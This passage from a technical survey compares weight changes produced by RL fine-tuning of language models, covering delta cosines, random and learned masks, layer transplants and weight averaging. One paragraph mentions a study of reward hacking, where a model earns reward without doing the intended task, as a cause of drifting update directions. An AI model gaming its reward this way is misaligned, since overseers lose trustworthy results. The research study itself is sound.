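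The DPO and SFT subspaces are closer than one would expect from their cosine. The smallest angle between them is 54.6°, whereas it would be roughly 80° to 85° for two random 10-dimensional subspaces in these matrices, so they are partly aligned. The remaining angles are much larger, and the median largest angle is 90°.

DPO also used a learning rate ten times lower, and that alone can change a delta's direction. In SFT, raising the learning rate tenfold produced a delta that had a cosine of only about 0.55 with the original and was about three times as long.

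Training Qwen3-4B-Instruct with online GRPO produced a delta whose cosine with SFT's was 0.025, compared with about 0.74 for offline GRPO. The paper concludes that training on the model's own answers, more than GRPO's loss, moves the delta away from SFT's. The learning rate, which the paper gives as 10⁻⁶ in one place and 10⁻⁵ in another, could also contribute.

The weight changes from online GRPO and online DAPO had a cosine of −0.16, so they pointed partly in opposite directions. Shared movement plus unrelated noise can produce a negative value of this size only if the noise is concentrated in few patterns, about 40 by the 1/√n rule. The negative cosine is surprising because the two algorithms are closely related, but it comes from one pair of runs, and the online part of the study has no second seed for comparison.

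Neither run changed the model's test scores much. The model solved 94.0% of the GSM8K mathematics problems before RL, 93.7% after GRPO and 93.3% after DAPO. On the 30 problems in AIME26, it solved one more after GRPO than before RL, and the same number after DAPO. The comparison may therefore reflect training noise more than what two successful RL runs have in common.

Differences in clipping, GRPO's limit on changes in token probability, could also have made the deltas point in different directions. GRPO usually applies the same limit to increases and decreases, while DAPO's is looser for increases. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) measures principal angles between gradient subspaces and argues that clipping can change an update's direction even when its length stays similar, because it removes some tokens' contributions to the gradient.

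The number of updates per batch of sampled answers matters for the same reason. Unlikely tokens dominate the gradient when there are few updates, but as updates increase, clipping removes more of their contributions and likely tokens come to dominate. Two runs that both use GRPO can therefore learn from different tokens if one makes 2 updates per batch and the other makes 16, as in two earlier studies that the paper compares.

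### Leading directions and how they move

Comparing whole deltas gives equal weight to parts of equal length, whether or not they improve the model. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, kept only the leading direction of each matrix's delta, scaled it up to the full delta's length and added it to the base model. Across many models and RL algorithms, this recovered an average of 99.17% of the RL-trained models' reasoning performance. Recovering the performance of SFT and distilled models took many more directions.

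In *Learning to Foresee* (Cai, Cao and colleagues, 2026), the largest gain in an RL delta averages between 20% and 33% of the delta's total length across matrices. The leading piece thus holds roughly 4% to 11% of the squared length. If the deltas from two runs had identical leading pieces and were otherwise unrelated, their cosine would be only about 0.04 to 0.11, so nearly orthogonal deltas could share the piece that matters most. Neither study compares this piece between independent runs, so whether it agrees remains to be tested.

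Different leading pieces wouldn't prove that two runs learned different things. In the 2025 experiments, several lower-ranked pieces improved reasoning substantially when added on their own, even though all the pieces of one delta are orthogonal to each other. So orthogonal changes can bring similar benefits within a single run, and the same may be true between runs.

The leading directions also shift during training. In *Learning to Foresee*, Cai and colleagues compared up to 20 leading directions at each checkpoint with those at the end of training. In on-policy distillation, the directions matched the final ones within the first 30% of training. In RL, they matched later and fluctuated more. Two RL runs compared early could therefore disagree only because neither has settled.

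This seems to conflict with the 2025 claim that the leading direction evolves almost linearly, but the two findings may be compatible, because a direction can change predictably and still differ from its final position for much of the run. The 2025 claim rests partly on a linear model that predicted a checkpoint's accuracy from its leading output direction, with an average R² of 0.914. Such a direction has far more coordinates than there are checkpoints, which makes a close fit easier to obtain even if the path isn't straight. Cai and colleagues also offer stronger evidence, since they used early checkpoints to predict later states with an average error below 5%.

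Overlap between two checkpoints of the same run provides a useful reference for judging overlap between runs. If the leading directions at steps 500 and 1,000 of one run have a subspace overlap of 0.4, an overlap of 0.3 with another run is substantial, though it would look weak on its own.

A run that learns to exploit its reward may also diverge from the others. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) compared the leading update directions in clean training and in reward hacking, where a model earns reward without doing the intended task. The directions drifted more in the reward-hacking run for every type of matrix. It is worth checking that both models learned the intended task before interpreting a low cosine.

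### Using a change of data as the yardstick

Because almost any two runs from one base model overlap more than random subspaces do, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?*, use real runs as the yardstick. They trained small models on the answers of a teacher whose weights mixed those of a long-reasoning model and a short-answer model. For each mixture, they split the training problems into two halves, a and b, and trained a separate LoRA adapter on each. Their ratio is

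R = (average overlap between adapters with different teachers and different halves) / (overlap between adapters with the same teacher and different halves)

The numerator compares the long-reasoning teacher on one half of the training problems with the mixed teacher on the other half. The denominator compares the mixed teacher on the two halves. Both comparisons are between different training problems, so the effect of the data should roughly cancel. A ratio near 1 means that changing the teacher adds little to the difference caused by changing the data, and a ratio near 0 means that changing the teacher moves the update into a different subspace.

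In each of three teacher families, the student's subspace shifted most around the mixture where the teacher stopped producing long, reflective answers. Answer length also fell most sharply there, so this result doesn't show whether the loss of reflection or the drop in length caused the shift.

The same design would work for RL. To compare GRPO with DAPO, a researcher would train a separate model with each algorithm on each half of a dataset, then measure the overlap between GRPO on half A and DAPO on half B, and between GRPO on half B and DAPO on half A. The overlap between the two GRPO runs and the overlap between the two DAPO runs would serve as baselines.

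*Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* shows how much the choice of baseline can affect the interpretation of overlap. In its plain fine-tuning runs, both SmolLM2 and Qwen2.5-0.5B show several times the random overlap. However, the ratio of the overlap between runs on different kinds of data to the overlap between runs on the same kind is 0.24 to 0.38 in SmolLM2 and 0.63 to 0.85 in Qwen2.5-0.5B.

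R can rise because its denominator falls. In one of Kim and colleagues' teacher–student combinations, R rose again after the shift because the overlap between the two data halves had fallen. Dividing by the geometric mean of the within-group overlaps for both conditions would make the ratio less dependent on either condition. It also makes sense to subtract the overlap expected by chance, k/d, from every overlap first. If the overlap between two GRPO runs on different halves barely exceeds k/d, the remainder is too small to divide by, and the ratio is not evidence about the algorithm.

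## Testing whether the shared weights are needed

Two RL runs may change the same weights because the model can't improve without changing them, or only because those weights respond most readily to training. Suppose a model's output is (10w₁ + w₂)x. The gradient of w₁ is ten times that of w₂, so plain SGD moves w₁ ten times as far, and w₁ accounts for 99% of the change in the output. Every run would mainly change w₁. But if we froze w₁, training w₂ alone could still produce the same output, though it would need a learning rate about 100 times higher to get there as fast.

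Masked training can distinguish these two cases, which overlap between runs can't do. The experimenter chooses a set of weights before training and sets the gradients of all the others to zero, so that they keep their base values. The set is sufficient if training it alone works as well as training the whole model. It is necessary if training only the other weights works worse than training the whole model. In the example, each weight is sufficient and neither is necessary.

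### Retraining a run inside its own mask

In a 2025 study, Mukherjee and colleagues tested whether training only the weights that change during full training is enough to reproduce its result. They trained all of a model's weights, recorded which ones had changed, then returned to the base model and trained only those, with the same data, hyperparameters and number of updates. They did this with DPO on an 8-billion-parameter Tulu model and with PRIME on Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

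The retrained DPO model had 94.0% of its weights within 10⁻⁵ of the fully trained model's, and the retrained PRIME model had 90.5%. At a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, all the weights matched. The DPO model's average score across five tests rose from 40.3 to 41.9, and the PRIME model's score on MATH500 rose from 69.8 to 72.2. With 500 questions, the standard error of a single PRIME score is about two points, so these results are better evidence of equal accuracy than of an improvement.

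Weights outside the mask match automatically because both models have the base model's values there, up to the tolerance, so the share of matching weights needs a baseline. In the public DPO and PRIME checkpoints, 81.4% and 77.0% of the weights, respectively, were unchanged. If the retrained models had the same sparsity, only about 68% and 59% of the weights that could differ matched. The looser tolerance is even easier to meet. Yu and colleagues compared ten RL and on-policy distillation checkpoints with their base models, and in eight of them at least 93% of the weights had moved by no more than 10⁻⁴.

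Rounding also makes the result unsurprising. If a weight's bf16 value never changes during a run, freezing it does not change the gradients of the other weights. Repeating the run with the same data and those weights frozen should then give almost the same model. Differences can still come from weights that changed and then returned to their original values, changes below the tolerance, and different sampled answers.

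So the updated set was sufficient for repeating the run that produced it. The experiment did not compare this mask with a random one, and the mask came from a run with the same data and hyperparameters. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest reusing part of a mask in later runs, such as hyperparameter sweeps, but did not test this.

### Twenty random masks

Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026), in *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, chose the weights at random instead. They trained Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters with GRPO for 100 to 150 steps, on mathematics problems or sorting names alphabetically. Each mask contained the same share of every weight tensor and stayed fixed throughout training.

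With 20 different masks of 1% of the weights, nearly all the runs matched or exceeded full training. The masks' average Jaccard overlap was about 0.005, as expected from random selection at this density. Adewuyi and colleagues conclude that a pretrained model contains a vast number of small sets of weights that RL can train successfully. The name of their hypothesis contrasts this with the lottery ticket hypothesis, in which researchers have to search for a good subnetwork.

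They then tried smaller masks, with five random masks at each density. Performance stayed close to that of full training with as few as 0.05% of the weights trained, but fell sharply at 0.01%, which is about 49,000 weights in the smaller model. Runs with random masks also collapsed more often than full training runs.

Adewuyi and colleagues conclude that performance depends mainly on how many weights are trainable, not on which ones. But the trainable weights can't all be in one layer. In their controls, training only the first or last layer did worse than training a random 1% of the model's weights in every combination of model and task they tried.

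The random masks also don't show that RL can do without the weights it usually changes. Suppose ordinary RL would change 20% of the smaller model's weights. A random 1% mask has about 4.9 million weights, so about a million of them would be among that 20%. That is far more than the number at which performance collapsed, so those weights alone might account for the success. To rule this out, an experiment would have to draw its masks only from weights that ordinary RL leaves unchanged.

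### Why the learning rate had to rise

The 1% masks used a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, compared with 10⁻⁶ for full training. A rough calculation gives the same factor of 100. Since Adam's steps are about one learning rate in size for every weight, the improvement from a small step along the gradient is roughly

improvement ≈ learning rate × sum of gradient sizes over the trained weights

A random 1% of the weights contributes about 1% of the sum, so the learning rate has to be 100 times higher to make up for it. The next table compares this rule with the rates that Adewuyi and colleagues chose after trying several.

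| Weights trained | Rate predicted by the rule | Rate used, 0.5B model | Rate used, 1.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ |
| 1% | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ |
| 0.1% | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ |
| 0.05% | 2 × 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ |
| 0.01% | 10⁻² | 10⁻³ | 4 × 10⁻³ |
| 0.001% | 10⁻¹ | 5 × 10⁻³ | 10⁻² |

The rates follow the rule fairly closely down to a density of 0.05% but fall well short of it at 0.01% and below, where performance also drops. At 0.01%, following the rule would move a weight of 0.02 by half its size in one step, which is too far for an approximation that assumes small steps. The lower limit on density may therefore reflect how far individual weights can move before training breaks down.

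A higher learning rate also removes most of the effect of rounding. At 10⁻⁴, one full-sized step can change the stored value of a weight of 0.02, while at 10⁻⁶ it takes about 61 steps. Weights that look untouched in ordinary RL can therefore take part in learning when the steps are large enough.

Better-chosen weights need a smaller increase in learning rate. *Beyond the Lottery Ticket* (Adewuyi, 2025), an earlier report on the 0.5-billion-parameter model and the sorting task, tested a mask containing the 1% of weights with the highest estimated Fisher information. This mask performed comparably to full training at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, while random 1% masks used 5 × 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴. By the rule above, the Fisher mask would hold about a fifth of the summed gradient size. The two kinds of mask shared hardly any weights but reached similar scores. This resembles the example with w₁ and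 w₂, in that some weights have more influence but the others can replace them.

### The Fisher-information argument

Adewuyi and colleagues also offer a theory of why random masks work. It uses the same approximation as the Three-Gate Theory, in which the Fisher information matrix F determines the KL divergence that a small weight change causes. They make three assumptions:

- A small number r of directions, the leading eigenvectors of F, account for nearly all of the model's sensitivity to weight changes.
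- Each of these directions is spread over many weights, with no weight dominating.
- Each training step is small enough for the approximation to hold.

Under the first and third assumptions, only the part of an update that lies in those r directions noticeably affects the model's answers. To have the same effect as a full update, a masked update must move the weights the right amount in each of the r directions. This gives r equations, with one unknown for each trainable weight. If there are more trainable weights than directions, and each direction is spread over enough weights that a random mask includes some of them, the equations should have a good approximate solution. Many different masks can then produce the same change in behaviour.

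The evidence for the first assumption comes from one run of the 0.5-billion-parameter model. Adewuyi and colleagues saved the gradient at each of 150 steps and estimated that about 44 directions accounted for most of the variation. But 150 gradients can't span more than 150 directions, even if many more matter. These were also training gradients averaged over batches, while the Fisher matrix is defined by the gradients of individual answers' log-probabilities. Adewuyi and colleagues acknowledge that the second assumption is hard to verify, and the success of the Fisher mask at a low learning rate suggests that the sensitivity is very unevenly spread.

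The theory also doesn't predict the number of trainable weights at which performance collapses. It requires that number to exceed 44 by an unspecified margin, but random masks began to fail at about 49,000.

One reason may be the part of the update outside the r directions, which the theory ignores. An update confined to a random 1% of the weights has to be about ten times as long as a full update to match it in the r directions, and about 99% of its squared length then lies in other directions. At a density of 0.01%, it has to be 100 times as long. Even if the model is only slightly sensitive to those other directions, the unwanted effects grow as the mask shrinks, which would also fit the more frequent collapses.

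Random masks also work in supervised training, which lacks the KL limit that Adewuyi and colleagues use to explain why they work in RL. *Random Masking Finds Winning Tickets for Parameter Efficient Fine-tuning* (2024) trained the 13-billion-parameter OPT-13b with SFT and found that masks of 0.1% and 0.001% performed within two percentage points of each other. Sparser masks again needed higher learning rates and ended further from the starting weights. These results favour an explanation based on pretrained models in general over one specific to RL.

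### Few numbers, but every weight

The lower limit near 0.01% applies to training individual weights. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to 91% accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics problems by adjusting only 13 numbers. Each number controls a pattern that spreads over whole matrices. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), which uses the same method, gives the weight change as

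ΔW = UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …)Vᵀ

Here U, Σ and V come from the leading part of the base matrix's SVD, the P matrices are random and fixed, and training adjusts only the numbers v. The method changes almost every entry of a matrix, so it doesn't use a sparse set of weights. It also keeps the update within the base matrix's principal directions, which Zhu and colleagues say RL avoids.

An experiment by Yu and colleagues also suggests that the exact positions of the changes matter little. They took the delta from on-policy distillation, kept the leading 1% of each matrix's directions and rescaled the result to the delta's original length. Such a low-rank change normally alters the whole matrix, including the weights that had not visibly changed. The rebuilt model scored 41.5% on the AIME24 mathematics problems, compared with 39.4% for the fully trained model and 29.2% for the base model. Treating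 an SFT delta the same way reduced the score to 1.7%.

### Experiments in which the choice of weights mattered

Zhu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B under several masks computed from the base model and reached the opposite conclusion from Adewuyi and colleagues. The scores below are averages over four mathematics benchmarks.

| Weights trained | Share of weights | Score after 320 steps | Score after 500 steps |
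|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 57.4 | 58.6 |
| Principal | 50% | 53.8 | 55.4 |
| Non-principal | 50% | 55.4 | 56.9 |
| Small | 59% | 56.7 | 57.8 |
| Small or non-principal | 74% | 56.2 | 58.4 |
| Random | 74% | 55.3 | 56.9 |

Training only the principal weights, which RL avoids according to Zhu and colleagues' theory, did worst at both points. They also measured the KL divergence between each model and the base model during training. It rose slowly when only the principal weights were trained, and it followed full training most closely when only the small or non-principal weights were trained. But KL divergence measures how far a model has moved from its base, so two models with the same divergence may have learned different things.

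The principal-only run seems to have kept learning, but slowly. After 500 steps, it scored the same as the non-principal run had after 320. We would expect this if every run used the standard learning rate of 10⁻⁶. Principal weights tend to be large, and at that rate fewer large weights than small ones can change their stored values, which gives a mask of small weights an advantage.

However, a higher learning rate might not improve the principal mask's results. Zhu and colleagues also tested PiSSA, a form of LoRA that starts training in a matrix's principal directions. At the higher learning rates, PiSSA often collapsed earlier than ordinary LoRA. This is evidence that training in principal directions is harder to keep stable, although a mask of individual entries isn't confined to those directions.

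It is less certain that the mask of small or non-principal weights beats the random mask than that the principal mask does poorly. After 500 steps, the mask of small or non-principal weights led the random mask by about 1.5 points, nearly all of it from AIME24, which has only 30 problems. The two tied on MATH500, and the random mask scored slightly higher on AMC23. With only one run per mask, we can't rule out that the lead is due to chance.

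Yu and colleagues found larger differences in on-policy distillation. They compared training all the weights with training only those that a full run had changed, and with training only a random set of the same density.

| Model and test | Full training | Learned mask | Random mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, AIME24 and AIME25 | 35.5% | 35.1% | 32.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, geometry problems | 55.7% | 54.2% | 52.3% |

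The scores are the highest each run reached. In a separate evaluation that allowed longer answers, the first base model averaged 26.8%. Relative to that score, the random mask kept about 70% of the gain from full training and the learned mask kept about 95%. Each model had one random mask, matched only for overall density.

These runs also used the same learning rate of 10⁻⁶ for every mask, which favours the learned mask because it was built from the weights that change visibly at that rate. If the full run visibly changed 17% of the weights, a random mask of the same size would contain only about 17% of those weights, so training with it would visibly change roughly 3% of the model's weights.

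### What explains the disagreement

| Study | Weights in the random mask | Learning rate compared with full training | Random masks tested | Result compared with full training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adewuyi and colleagues | 1% | 100 times higher | 20 | Equal or better in nearly all runs |
| Zhu and colleagues | 74% | Same | 1 | 1.7 to 2.1 points lower |
| Yu and colleagues | About 17% to 33% | Same | 1 per model | 2.6 to 3.4 points lower |

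Density can't explain the difference, because the smallest random masks did best. Model size is also an unlikely cause, since all three studies include a model with about 1.5 billion parameters. None of them trained a model larger than about 3.8 billion parameters under a mask, so they don't show whether location matters more or less in larger models.

The measure of success doesn't explain it either, because all three studies report accuracy. The measure does matter when comparing random masks with the retraining test of Mukherjee and colleagues, who also required the retrained weights to nearly match those from the full run. A random 1% mask can't meet that standard, because it freezes 99% of the weights that full training would have changed and moves the rest much further. This mismatch doesn't matter if the goal is a model that solves the same problems.

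The learning rate is the most likely explanation. Adewuyi and colleagues tuned it for each density and found that random masks needed a much higher rate than full training. The other two studies kept the rate that suited full training, so their results suggest that the usual weights learn faster at that rate. This is a weaker claim than saying that RL needs those weights.

Task difficulty remains a serious alternative explanation. Sorting names and solving GSM8K problems may require smaller weight changes than the competition problems in the other studies, and the runs lasted only 100 to 150 steps. Adewuyi and colleagues acknowledge that harder tasks might need more trainable weights.

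Results with SGD are weak evidence that location matters when very few weights change. In *Do We Need Adam?*, Mukherjee and colleagues found that SGD scored close to AdamW on Qwen3-8B while visibly changing only about 0.01% of the weights, a share that hardly grew during training. Random masks fail at that density in the smaller Qwen2.5 models. But 0.01% of 8 billion is about 800,000 weights, slightly more than the number random masks needed in the 1.5-billion-parameter model. SGD may therefore have succeeded because it changed enough weights, even if their location was unimportant.

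### Transferring a mask between runs

A decisive experiment would take a mask from one run and use it in another. Yu and colleagues came close by using an RL run's mask for distillation. Training succeeded, but the results were generally weaker than with distillation's own mask. The weaker results are hard to interpret because the two masks differed in density and, in the geometry experiment, the RL run had changed only 27% of the weights that distillation later changed.

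A better version would start with a full-parameter RL run, run A, save its weights in 32-bit precision, and select the 5% of weights in each matrix that changed most. Run B would start from the same base model with a new seed and be repeated under each of the following conditions.

| Weights trained in run B | Purpose |
|---|---|
| All | Reference for full training |
| Run A's 5% | Tests whether one run's weights are sufficient for another |
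| The 5% that moved furthest in a full version of run B | Shows the best result to expect with hindsight |
| All weights whose stored values did not change in run A | Tests whether the usual weights are necessary |
| A random 5% of those unchanged weights, matched to run A's 5% in weight size | Tests necessity at equal density |
| A random 5% of all weights, matched in weight size | Tests whether location matters beyond weight size |
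| A random 5% of all weights, matched only for density in each matrix | Shows the effect of weight size |

The two conditions with unchanged weights exclude every weight that visibly changed in run A, not just the top 5%. If they excluded only the top 5%, the remaining weights would still include most of those that ordinary RL changes.

Every condition, including full training, needs its own learning rate. Five rates from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴ would cover the factor of 20 that the rule predicts for a random 5% mask, with some margin. The experimenter should choose the best rate on validation problems, then train again with at least four new seeds and score the models on separate test problems. Each new seed should use a new random mask, or a mask from a different run A, so the result doesn't depend on one lucky mask. This takes 35 runs for tuning and 28 for the final comparison, plus the runs that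 supply the masks. The experiment would be feasible with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and should include problems as hard as those in AIME.

Accuracy should be the main measure. To see whether each masked model also behaves like the fully trained run B, the experimenter could compute the KL divergence between them and compare it with the divergence between two full runs with different seeds. Abilities unrelated to the training task are also worth testing, because Adewuyi and colleagues suspect that random masks cause more forgetting by including principal weights, but leave this for future work.

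The usual weights are needed for a task if training only the weights in run A's mask matches full training, while training only the unchanged weights falls short at every learning rate. If training the unchanged weights does equally well at a high enough rate, the usual weights aren't needed, though training them might still take fewer steps or work at a lower rate. The results should therefore include the whole learning-rate sweep as well as the best score. If run A's mask beats random masks matched only for density but not those also matched for weight size, its advantage comes from containing small weights, and a researcher could choose an equally good mask from the base model without doing run A.

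## What a shared location says about where RL acts

Masked training tests whether a model can learn by updating only a given set of weights. Neither that test nor finding that two runs changed the model in the same place shows which part of the trained model produces the new behaviour.

| Runs agree on | What this supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | Looking at those layers first in a new run | Whether the changes there cause the improvement |
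| Individual weights | Those weights move readily in this base model under this training setup | Whether the runs moved them the same way, or needed to |
| Subspace | The runs changed the response to similar inputs, or wrote to similar outputs | Whether they connected inputs to outputs in the same way |
| Direction | The runs made partly the same change, which can be added or subtracted | Which part of the change produces the behaviour |
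| Effect | The runs taught similar behaviour on the tested inputs | Which weights produce it |

To find out whether a location matters, someone has to alter it and measure what happens to the model's behaviour.

### Large changes with small effects

*What a Weight Update Buys* defines leverage as the ratio of a real weight change's effect to that of a random change of the same size. Leverage varies greatly between training stages.

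| Stage | Length of the change relative to the weights | Leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Late pretraining | 37–38% | 0.78–0.95 |
| SFT | 15–16% | 5.4–5.7 |
| RLVR from a pretrained model | 0.06–0.15% | 388–1,508 |
| DPO | about 0.01–0.1% | 378–22,570 |

For small changes, the total effect grows with leverage times the square of the relative length, so a change with high leverage can still have a small effect. That product is about 0.13 for SFT and 0.0007 for a typical RLVR run, so SFT still changes the predictions roughly 200 times as much, although the approximation is poor for a change as large as SFT's. Within a run, a layer that moved a third as far as another has the larger effect if its leverage is more than nine times as high, so ranking layers by distance moved can misidentify those with the largest effect.

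The study also repeated the DPO stage of OLMo-2-1B twice, with different data orders. Both reruns matched the released model's change to within 1% in length and 4% in leverage. After rounding, they left 47.8% and 47.9% of the weights unchanged, compared with 47.9% in the released model. These are all totals, so they would match even if each run had changed different weights.

Jin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Ability Transfer and Recovery via Modularized Parameters Localization*, compared changes in weights with changes in activations, the numbers a model computes while running. They ranked the output channels of all matrices (each row produces one channel) in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and its mathematical counterpart, once by weight difference and once by activation difference. Of the channels in the top 1% by activation difference, only 3.8% to 5.6% were also in the top 1% by weight difference,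 compared with the 1% expected by chance.

Some mismatch is inevitable, because a row's output also changes when its inputs from earlier layers change. The two models also differ in more than RL. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that the most heavily changed weights are the ones that behave most differently.

### Undoing and transplanting a change

Two causal tests each target one part of the weight delta, such as the change to a single layer. The first undoes that change by restoring the base model's weights in that layer of the trained model. The second transplants the change by adding it to the base model or to another run.

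The tests can disagree. Let v be the part under test and r the rest of the delta. If g is the gradient of the reward at the base model and H the matrix of its second derivatives, then for small changes

gain from adding v to the base model = g·v + ½vᵀHv

loss from removing v from the trained model = g·v + ½vᵀHv + vᵀHr

The extra term, vᵀHr, is the interaction between v and the rest of the delta. *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* (2026) uses a similar decomposition to study how RL in one domain harms another, and warns that an intervention's sparsity alone doesn't establish localization.

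Suppose RL raises a score by 10 points, and the gain requires changes in both layer 10 and layer 20. Undoing either change removes the whole gain, but adding either one to the base model gains nothing. If either change is enough alone, undoing one loses nothing and adding one gains all 10 points. A researcher who ran only one of these tests would reach opposite conclusions about the same layer in the two cases.

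Both tests need controls, because any outside change might disrupt a model. Kshirsagar applied six interventions to his chess model's internal reasoning steps, since an effect that appears under only one may be a side effect of that intervention. A good control for transplanted weight changes keeps each change's size and position but randomizes its sign.

When donor and recipient have different starting checkpoints, the transplant should include only what RL changed. *Selective Transfer of RL Updates for Visual Reasoning* (2026) splits the difference between the two models into the gap that existed before RL and the update made during RL. Ordinary interpolation adds part of both to the recipient, so an improvement might come entirely from the earlier gap.

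### Where the tests place the improvement

In *Learning to Foresee*, Cai and colleagues restored the base model's embedding table in models trained with RL and with on-policy distillation, and reasoning performance hardly changed. They then added the updates to the base model one block of layers at a time. For both methods, the updates to the MLPs in the middle layers produced the largest gains. RL had changed the first and last layers much more than distillation had, but the updates to those layers improved performance little.

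This result can be right even though Ghosh and colleagues improved a model's programming by training only its first two and last two layers. The outer layers may contribute little when the whole model is trained, but still be able to improve it when they are the only layers trained.

*What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (2026) used both transplants and freezing to study models that take images as well as text. Transplanting groups of layers linked the RL gains to the middle and late layers. Freezing the late layers during RL substantially reduced performance, while freezing the early layers gave better results than ordinary RL.

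The other layers can adapt to compensate for a layer frozen during training, but not for one whose changes are undone afterward. If undoing a layer's changes hurts performance but freezing the layer doesn't, that layer holds part of the solution in that run, but RL could have put that part elsewhere.

None of these studies transplants a layer between two RL runs that differ only in seed. *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* comes closest, but it used supervised training. It paired one seed's LoRA adapter with the readout trained alongside another seed's adapter. The score fell by only 0.0012, less than the variation between seeds, even though the adapters' weight changes were almost orthogonal.

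### Averaging and interpolating between runs

The third test moves in a straight line from one run to another:

weights = base + (1 − α)ΔW₁ + αΔW₂

The researcher measures reward at several values of α from 0 to 1. If reward somewhere in between falls well below its value at both ends, there is a barrier between the two solutions. The midpoint is the average of the two models' weights.

Wu and colleagues averaged six pairs of public RLVR models trained on mathematics. Every average scored lower than both of its parent models on GSM8K and the harder MATH benchmark. The table shows one RL pair and one SFT pair at each size, with accuracies in percent.

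| Pair | Test | Base | Parents | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL, 1.5B | GSM8K | 57.2 | 58.6, 67.2 | 55.6 |
| RL, 1.5B | MATH | 33.9 | 52.8, 67.5 | 47.3 |
| RL, 7B | GSM8K | 86.0 | 87.3, 90.8 | 82.4 |
| RL, 7B | MATH | 71.5 | 72.5, 80.1 | 63.0 |
| SFT, 1.5B | GSM8K | 57.2 | 60.1, 76.6 | 70.1 |
| SFT, 1.5B | MATH | 33.9 | 40.8, 57.2 | 45.3 |
| SFT, 7B | GSM8K | 86.0 | 86.8, 86.2 | 94.2 |
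| SFT, 7B | MATH | 71.5 | 71.5, 45.5 | 71.9 |

The averaged 7B SFT model scored higher than both of the models it was made from. The averaged 1.5B SFT model beat the mean of its source models' scores on GSM8K but not on MATH, so the contrast between RL and SFT is less clear than the 7B result suggests.

Averaging two runs halves each run's change. If the two changes share nothing, the average's score should fall somewhat towards the base model's, even if the changes don't conflict. This can't explain the 7B RL results, because all three averages scored below the base model on both tests.

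Wu and colleagues attribute the accuracy lost in averaging to the near-orthogonality of RL changes, but a seventh pair, the mathematics model DeepScaleR and the programming model DeepCoder, counts against this. 18.45% of the weights changed in both models, and only 1.92% moved in opposite directions. About 90% of the shared weights moved the same way, which suggests that the two models may share some training history. Averaging them still cut accuracy on the HumanEval programming test to 15.2%, from 32.9% and 36.6% for the separate models.

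The evaluation may be part of the problem. DeepCoder scored 57.3% on MATH but only 4.8% on the easier GSM8K, which looks more like a failure to format or extract answers than bad arithmetic. Two different 1.5B pairs also have identical average-model scores on both tests, possibly because of a copying error. A useful control would be to halve a single model's delta and evaluate the result in the same way.

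The counts of shared weights for the 7B RL pair in the table are consistent with its near-zero cosines. Both runs changed 11.53% of all weights, compared with 3.3% expected by chance. They moved 5.60% of all weights in opposite directions, so the signs agreed for only 51.4% of the shared weights. If all the changes were the same size, the cosine would be about 0.02.

Orthogonal solutions don't always have a barrier between them. *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* interpolated between two SFT runs with different seeds, whose weight deltas had low cosine similarity, and the loss changed by only 0.004 at the midpoint. However, both were LoRA runs of the same recipe, while Wu and colleagues' RL models came from different projects.

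*Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* interpolated between a model trained with GRPO and one trained with evolution strategies. The weight changes from the two methods were almost exactly orthogonal, yet the intermediate models often matched or beat both originals. So a GRPO model can be averaged with a solution that looks unrelated without losing performance.

The best evidence from RL seeds comes from materials science. *Weight-Space Programming for Materials Science* (2026) examined five RL runs that rewarded MatterGen, a model that generates crystal structures, for crystals that resist compression. The weight changes from two seeds had a cosine similarity of only 0.21. The base model's crystals averaged 72 gigapascals and one run's averaged 95, but adding the mean of all five runs' weight changes to the base model gave 108.

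If every pair of seeds had that cosine, the mean delta would be only about 61% as long as a single seed's delta. The shorter change worked better, which suggests that the part shared by the seeds produced most of the improvement. But in a second generator, CrystalFlow, the mean delta had no significant effect.

Interpolation also needs a control for how much a model's weights can change before it loses a trained behaviour. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) trained models to answer in a given language by two methods, and found no barrier between the two solutions in any of 33 model-language combinations. Moving the same distance in a random direction removed the behaviour every time.

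Whether a barrier appears also depends on what is measured. *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* reports a barrier between RIFT and DPO, but the losses it quotes along the path, 3.82, 7.06 and 8.64, only rise to the DPO model's loss. That model has the highest loss but also the highest accuracy. The loss scores the final answer immediately after the question, which penalizes a model that reasons at length first. Measuring reward avoids this problem.

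### Similar function, different weights

Park and Cho (2026), in *Platonic Task Arithmetic*, compared how fine-tuning changed the function and the weights of models that match images with text. They measured functional change as the change in similarity between each image and each prompt in a fixed set. Across 18 pairs of seeds, the functional changes agreed at 0.93 to 0.97, while the weight changes agreed at only 0.14 to 0.24. Training was supervised and used rank-4 LoRA, whose random starting matrix lowers the agreement between weights, so full-parameter RL might show a smaller gap.

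How closely models agree in function depends on the measure. Park and Cho found that functional changes in different models agreed about equally well on a car-recognition task (0.81) and a satellite-image task (0.79). But transferring the change from one model to another lost 61% of the available gain on cars and 11% on satellite images. For RL, comparing full answers on held-out problems would be better than relying on one summary of the outputs.

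### RL effects small enough to interpret

A full delta has billions of entries, so one way to see what RL does is to train far fewer parameters. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) froze Qwen2.5-Math-7B and used RL to train a single steering vector, a list of numbers added to the residual stream at one layer for every token.

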